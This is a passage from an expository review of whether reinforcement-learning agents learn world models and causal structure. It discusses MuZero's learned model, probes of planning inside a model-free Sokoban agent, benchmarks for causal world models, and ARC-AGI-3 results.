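But the training objective ties the model to the agent's own way of playing. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a mild assumption, that reducing a variant of MuZero's training error also reduces the model's error in estimating the value of the policy that produced the data. The proof doesn't extend to other policies, and planning requires comparing the current policy with others.

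*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model predicts rewards under policies other than the agent's own. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. Predictions one step ahead were almost perfect, but the errors grew with every further step, even for the agent's own policy. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also gave poor estimates of how well the better policies the same agents learned later would perform.

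He and colleagues next examined how much these errors limit planning. MuZero's search doesn't treat all actions equally. At each point, it explores the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value, π(a) the probability that the trained policy gives it, N the number of visits to that point so far and N(a) the number of times the search has tried the action. The factor c changes very slowly. If the policy gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, the first gets a bonus 90 times as large when the search has tried both equally often.

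When He and colleagues made π give every action the same probability, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model. (They also removed MuZero's value network from the search, so that the search relied more on the model.) The trained policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model gives usable predictions.

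In Rezende and colleagues' terms, MuZero's model is approximately correct for a small set of interventions, those close to what the agent already does. According to He and colleagues, the model probably helps MuZero mainly by giving its networks a richer way to represent values and policies. The results in Go suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, but the three simpler tasks show that a program can plan with a model and play well without being able to predict the results of most other ways of acting.

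### Planning in a network trained without a model

An agent trained by a purely model-free method can also pass a test for model-based learning. A recurrent network carries information forward from one step to the next, so it can learn to adjust its behaviour within a task while its weights stay fixed. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a recurrent network that learned a version of the two-step task through model-free training, yet the standard analysis of its choices showed the pattern of a model-based learner. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Wang and colleagues (2018) built on this result to suggest that the prefrontal cortex is a similar system, in which slow model-free learning shapes a network that then learns quickly by itself.

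This is weak evidence that the network learned a transition model. The network was trained extensively on a version of the task in which planning earns more reward. Under those conditions, Akam and colleagues' "latent-state" strategy does well and looks like planning, so the network may have learned that strategy instead.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines both the choices and the internal computation of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by a model-free method from 250 million moves. Its network runs three rounds of computation before each move, and each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

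Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever will. The other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever will. They trained simple probes to read these facts from the 32 numbers. For each possible answer k, such as "left" or "never", a probe calculates a score

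score of k = w · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers for that square and w is a list of weights for that answer. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that could see only the board, so they were reading something that the network had worked out.

Together, the answers for the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the agent first laid out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five moves before acting, its plans became more accurate during the wait. During training, the plans appeared at about the same stage as the agent's ability to solve more puzzles when it had extra time before acting.

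To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues altered them. They designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, where the agent would normally choose the short one. They added the weights for "never" to the network's numbers on each square of the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long route. The network had to fill in the rest of the long route itself. For comparison, they made changes of about the same size using random weights. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle the long way.

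| Altered layer | Walking route, plan weights | Walking route, random weights | Box route, plan weights | Box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied widely between sets of random weights, but the plan weights worked better on average in every comparison. The agent could have ignored the changes, as the Othello network could have, so Richens and colleagues' warning about circular tests barely applies here.

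This is much better evidence of planning than choices in the two-step task. It also shows that "model-free" can describe how researchers trained an agent without describing what it learned. But the probes found a plan, meaning the agent's expectations about its own moves and their effects on the boxes. They didn't find a separate transition model that the agent could use for a different goal. Nothing in Sokoban is hidden, and boxes move only when the agent pushes them, so an agent can plan perfectly there without having to distinguish a cause from a sign.

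### Scoring models on interventions

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) tests more directly whether world models learn causes. It uses two simple environments whose causal graphs the researchers can choose. In one, heavier blocks push lighter ones, and a block's weight may or may not show in its colour. In the other, which imitates chemistry, an action sets the colour of one object regardless of its usual causes, and the colours of objects further along the causal graph may then change too. A model must predict the effect of each action from images alone.

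Ke and colleagues compared plain networks, which treat the whole scene as one unit, with two kinds of network that represent each object separately. The first considers every pair of objects but gives their relations no direction. It did well when each action affected at most one other object, but had trouble with long chains of causes. The second, which they call modular, can represent one object as affecting another without the reverse, and it performed best as the causal graphs grew.

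The test episodes used randomly chosen actions, so no confounder could influence the choice of action. With enough experience of such actions, even a plain network could learn what each one does, as Schulte and Poupart's lemma implies. The structured networks' advantage must therefore be that they learn more from limited data. For example, five objects linked in a chain, each with five possible colours, have 5⁵ = 3,125 colourings. With 25 possible actions, a transition table needs 78,125 rows. A causal graph of the chain needs only 5 probabilities for the first object and 25 for each of the other four, or 105 in all.

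In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight existing world models a module that learns a causal graph. To test a model, they changed one variable in a scene, such as the position of a body moving under gravity, and simulated what would follow. The model then had to pick the correct next image from a set of candidates. In an environment with three bodies attracting one another, the module raised the share of correct first choices by an average of 102.5 per cent, roughly doubling it. In one case the share rose from 11 to 41 per cent. The gains were smaller in the other environments.

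Ding and colleagues call these questions counterfactuals, but answering them doesn't require hindsight about what actually happened next. They do test the stronger reading of the claim, because they concern interventions on variables other than the agent's action. The standard models did badly on them in the three-body environment, and the best-documented improvement still left the model wrong more often than right.

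It's less clear that the causal graph produced the improvement. Training with the module added two stages to the basic training of a world model, including further training of the part that predicts the next state. The module also learned from the true positions and speeds where the simulator could supply them. A plain network might also have improved with the same extra training and information.

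*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes a fairer comparison, in which plain and structured models receive the same amount of computation and are then tested on interventions unlike any in their training. If the plain models did as well, the case for building in causal structure would be "overstated". Otherwise, plain models should cope with familiar actions but do much worse with new objects and delayed effects. Neither Ke and colleagues' results nor Ding and colleagues' settle whether plain predictive models would do as well with equal training.

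True hindsight questions are even harder to score. Suppose a self-driving car skids, and its makers want to know whether braking earlier would have prevented it. The model must infer from the actual skid how slippery the road was, then keep the road equally slippery in the imagined case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that, without this step, the result is only "conditional generation with causal language attached". *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that several models can fit the same data perfectly but give quite different counterfactual answers, as with the gambler's two casinos. Most datasets also contain only what happened, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes, so there is nothing to check a counterfactual answer against. A simulator can rerun the skid with earlier braking, but the accuracy of the answer then depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

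### Unfamiliar games

Language models make it harder to tell whether an agent has any model of its environment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes a method by Hao and colleagues in which a language model suggests possible reasoning steps and predicts where each would lead. A search then compares the resulting lines of reasoning. This resembles planning with a world model, but better answers to reasoning problems don't by themselves show that the language model has learned how actions change an environment.

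ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, is a better test because the agent has to act. When the games came out, people could solve all of them and leading AI models scored under 1 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models (ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026).

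These scores show that artificial agents can now learn how a new environment works by acting in it, well enough to win. This is a large advance over the networks that Tsividis and colleagues compared with people. The difference between Astra's two scores shows that the result depends partly on the software around the model.

The scores can't be used to tell what form this knowledge takes, because an agent could do as well with a good description of the situation as with rules about causes. The competence theorems guarantee that an agent's choices contain a model only if the agent can handle every goal or every change, and winning a set of games doesn't establish that. A game could distinguish a description from causal rules if it included the timer-box test and scored only the player's first move after switching on the light.
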